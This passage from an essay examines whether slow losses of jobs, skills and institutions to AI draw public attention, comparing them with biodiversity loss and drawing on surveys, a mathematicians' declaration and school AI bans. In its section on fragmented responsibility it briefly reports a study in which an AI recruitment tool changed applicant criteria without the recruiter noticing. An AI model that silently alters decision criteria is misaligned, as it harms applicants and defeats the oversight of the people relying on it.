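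According to The Heritage Alliance, Daniel Carpenter, who led the research for an earlier edition, considered the list vital for drawing attention to the crafts most at risk. It has had some success. The Guardian covered the 2025 edition, as did the BBC in *Clog making and thatching*. Figurehead carvers would otherwise rarely make the national news. Heritage Crafts has also announced grants to help save endangered crafts. But the coverage came when the charity published an update, and nobody seems to have measured public interest between editions. The United States has no equivalent national inventory, so comparing the two countries might show whether the list makes a lasting difference.

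A similar list for professional skills would need to count how many people can still do a task unaided and how many are learning to. Heritage Crafts' definition excludes most of these skills, such as debugging a program or reading an X-ray, because they don't depend on working with traditional materials by hand. The usual statistics for institutions can't replace this count, because they measure the number of degrees, verdicts or articles, which AI could increase while people did less of the work.

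### A post that nobody advertised

A layoff happens on a particular day, and large employers in the United States generally have to give 60 days' notice of one, so journalists often know about it beforehand. When a firm instead decides not to advertise a post, there is no date to report, and the graduate who would have got the job never finds out. Much of the fall in young Americans' employment in occupations exposed to AI has come from posts that firms never advertised.

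The loss of a route into a profession sometimes does produce an event, such as the closure of a training school, which its students and teachers notice. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that the market for coding bootcamps, which train people for their first programming jobs, has shrunk sharply, and quotes a co-founder who blamed AI for making the business unviable.

The loss of a skill has no date either, unless the tool fails on a day when people need it. Institutions can have scandals, as in 2023, when a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Newspapers around the world reported it, but the story was about lawyers who got caught. A slow decline in how carefully lawyers read real cases would be much harder to report. A failure caused by lost skills might hold attention for months, as the Krefeld insect study did, but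 only if someone linked the failure to its cause, which took a long time with India's vultures.

### Who hands over the work

The companies that make the best-known AI systems are easy to name. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a national survey by Elon University, found that in May 2026, 43% of American adults had used ChatGPT in the past week and 38% had used Google's Gemini. In this respect, the AI industry resembles the fossil fuel industry more than it resembles the many businesses behind habitat loss.

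AI companies don't decide which tasks people hand over. Suppose a firm buys recruitment software that uses an AI company's model. A manager tells recruiters to use it for a first ranking, a recruiter starts accepting the ranking without reading every application, and soon nobody reads the applications near the bottom. The AI company didn't ask for that, the manager expected people to check, and the recruiter had 300 applications to get through. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), a study of how recruiters use AI, reports a small, real example in which AI changed the criteria for judging applicants and a recruiter "didn't notice". Another participant said they could not do their job without ChatGPT.

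Carbon Majors assigns emissions to oil companies, but nobody can assign lost skills to AI companies in the same way, because one person learns from the same model that another uses to do their work. Responsibility for the loss of both roles and skills is therefore fragmented. It is less fragmented for institutions with a central authority, since a court or school board can decide for everyone in the institution.

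Americans who want someone to blame for losses to AI can blame the AI companies, but many people also expect the companies to help. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. But in the Elon survey, 39% expected the companies to be very or extremely effective in helping people adapt to AI, a larger share than expected this of universities, schools or employers.

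### A tool that covers the loss

The explanation that harm goes unnoticed because it is hidden applies especially well to AI. AI could hide a loss of skill the way fertiliser hides worn-out soil, but it would also have caused the loss. In the radiation departments, the administrator doubted there was a problem because the figures were good, but those figures came from the same tool that may have weakened people's judgement.

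Three other explanations carry over less well. The first is obscure terminology. "Deskilling" and "gradual disempowerment" are obscure too, but "AI is taking our jobs" needs no explaining. The second is that biodiversity loss lacked the kind of public controversy that AI already has. The third is that more dramatic dangers might draw attention away from slow losses, as some people think climate change does with biodiversity. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that deskilling and addiction are overlooked AI risks. However, there was little sign that climate change drew attention away from biodiversity, and nobody has shown a similar effect for AI.

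The table shows how far the main conditions hold for each kind of loss. Any evidence in the last column supports only the existence of the condition, and the claim that the condition affects attention still rests on analogy.

| Condition | Roles | Skills | Institutions | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost contact | Yes, for beginners who are never hired | Yes, if people hand over the task itself | Yes, where people stop taking part | Mixed evidence from short experiments on skills, and one website |
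| Shifting baselines | Not yet | Not yet, but people can retest skills | Not yet, and archives help a little | Arithmetic and analogy |
| No single metric | No for jobs, yes for judgement | Yes, except partly for crafts | Yes | Evidence from job data |
| Few felt events | Yes for unadvertised posts, no for layoffs | Mostly | Partly, since there are scandals | Evidence on hiring, otherwise analogy |
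| Fragmented responsibility | Yes | Yes | Less where one body decides | A study of recruiters, otherwise analogy |
| Hidden harm | Partly | Yes | Probably | Evidence from one hospital group, otherwise analogy |

### What people say about others and about themselves

Surveys find widespread concern about losses to AI, which suggests that these losses are harder to overlook than the disappearance of the Chinese paddlefish. In October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). A month earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, and that young adults increasingly fear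 for jobs. In the Elon survey, 64% agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks.

People are much less worried about their own abilities than about other people's. The table includes figures from an earlier Pew survey, which Kennedy, Yam and colleagues reported in 2025.

| Subject | People in general or society | Respondents themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking (Rainie and Anderson) | 15% are confident that people will keep the ability, 55% are not | 42% of AI users say theirs has improved, 8% say it has worsened |
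| Creativity (Kennedy and colleagues for people in general, Gottfried and colleagues for respondents) | 16% expect AI to improve it, 53% expect it to worsen | About 20% say chatbots help theirs, 11% say they hurt it |
| Effect over 20 years (Gottfried and colleagues) | 40% expect a negative effect | 31% expect a negative effect |

These answers could mean that people don't notice their own decline, but there are other possible explanations. For critical thinking and creativity, the questions about others concern the future and those about oneself concern the present, so someone could consistently give both answers. Many users may also be right that they have benefited so far. Quite a few do see a problem in their own behaviour. In the Elon survey, 39% of users said they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers, and 51% felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking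 shortcuts. Pew Research Center's *Unlike older Americans, adults under 30 are just as likely to think* (2026) shows that younger adults are as likely to say chatbots hurt their creativity as help it.

Unlike other species, people can tell pollsters how they feel about what is happening to them. That doesn't settle how much attention slow losses will get, since people also express great concern for nature, yet biodiversity loss still gets little attention. People can also pay attention to AI in general without noticing a slow loss of skills. What people do unprompted is better evidence of their attention than their survey answers.

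### The mathematicians' declaration

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September 2026. Tao (2026), one of the 25, also posted it on his blog. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they object that AI companies treat these problems as a benchmark, while mathematicians see a solution as a means to understanding.

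The medallists write that in the past, a solution to a famous problem brought new ideas, which other mathematicians spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn them from a textbook. AI companies often announce solutions in a rush, without a proper write-up. If no mathematicians take up the ideas, the "human transmission chain" breaks. The medallists also point out that supervisors often give students problems to develop their skills. They fear a similar loss in other fields where years of training produce understanding as well as results.

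The declaration describes a gradual loss of skills and of an institution while that loss is still at an early stage. It attracted over 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). In one of those responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, says the objections "will not age well". He argues that standards of mathematical understanding have always changed, and that some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, published his reasons for not signing.

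This case also fits some of the explanations for why problems attract attention. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, notes that the declaration came a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. The medallists therefore had a recent event to respond to, and they also had companies to blame and opponents to argue with. Most occupations are worse placed to raise an alarm, because mathematicians keep careful records of who proved what and journalists listen to Fields medallists more readily than to payroll clerks.

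### School restrictions in New York and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of AI. New York City banned AI tools for students up to eighth grade (roughly age 14) for the school year and allowed older students a limited set of approved tools (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). The ban covers nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the city's total (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use*). Los Angeles barred its estimated 378,000 students from using generative AI on district devices for a year (Mills Rodrigo, 2026).

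The districts acted without a disaster forcing them to. In March, New York had proposed much looser guidelines that left most decisions to individual teachers. Parents protested, the schools chancellor admitted the draft had "missed the mark", and the district put it on hold. A coalition of teachers, parents and students had been campaigning for a moratorium since the previous autumn. Kyle DeAngelis, a teacher in the coalition, was surprised by how quickly the movement had grown and thought it reflected what parents and teachers were seeing in schools.

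This is strong evidence against the idea that people can't notice a slow loss until it is over. Parents and teachers see children's work every day, and they acted before anyone had measured a lasting decline in what students could do. But they were concerned about more than skills. Klein mentions overreliance on technology in general, and one New York teacher told Mills Rodrigo that she was worried about teenagers' mental health. Students can also still use AI on their own devices at home under the restrictions, and most other districts have not forbidden it.

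Both districts have restricted AI before. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York blocked it the following month. By May 2023 New York's chancellor was ready to embrace it, and by August Los Angeles was considering looser rules. Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition if the districts try to relax the new restrictions. Each district has a year to develop a longer-term policy.
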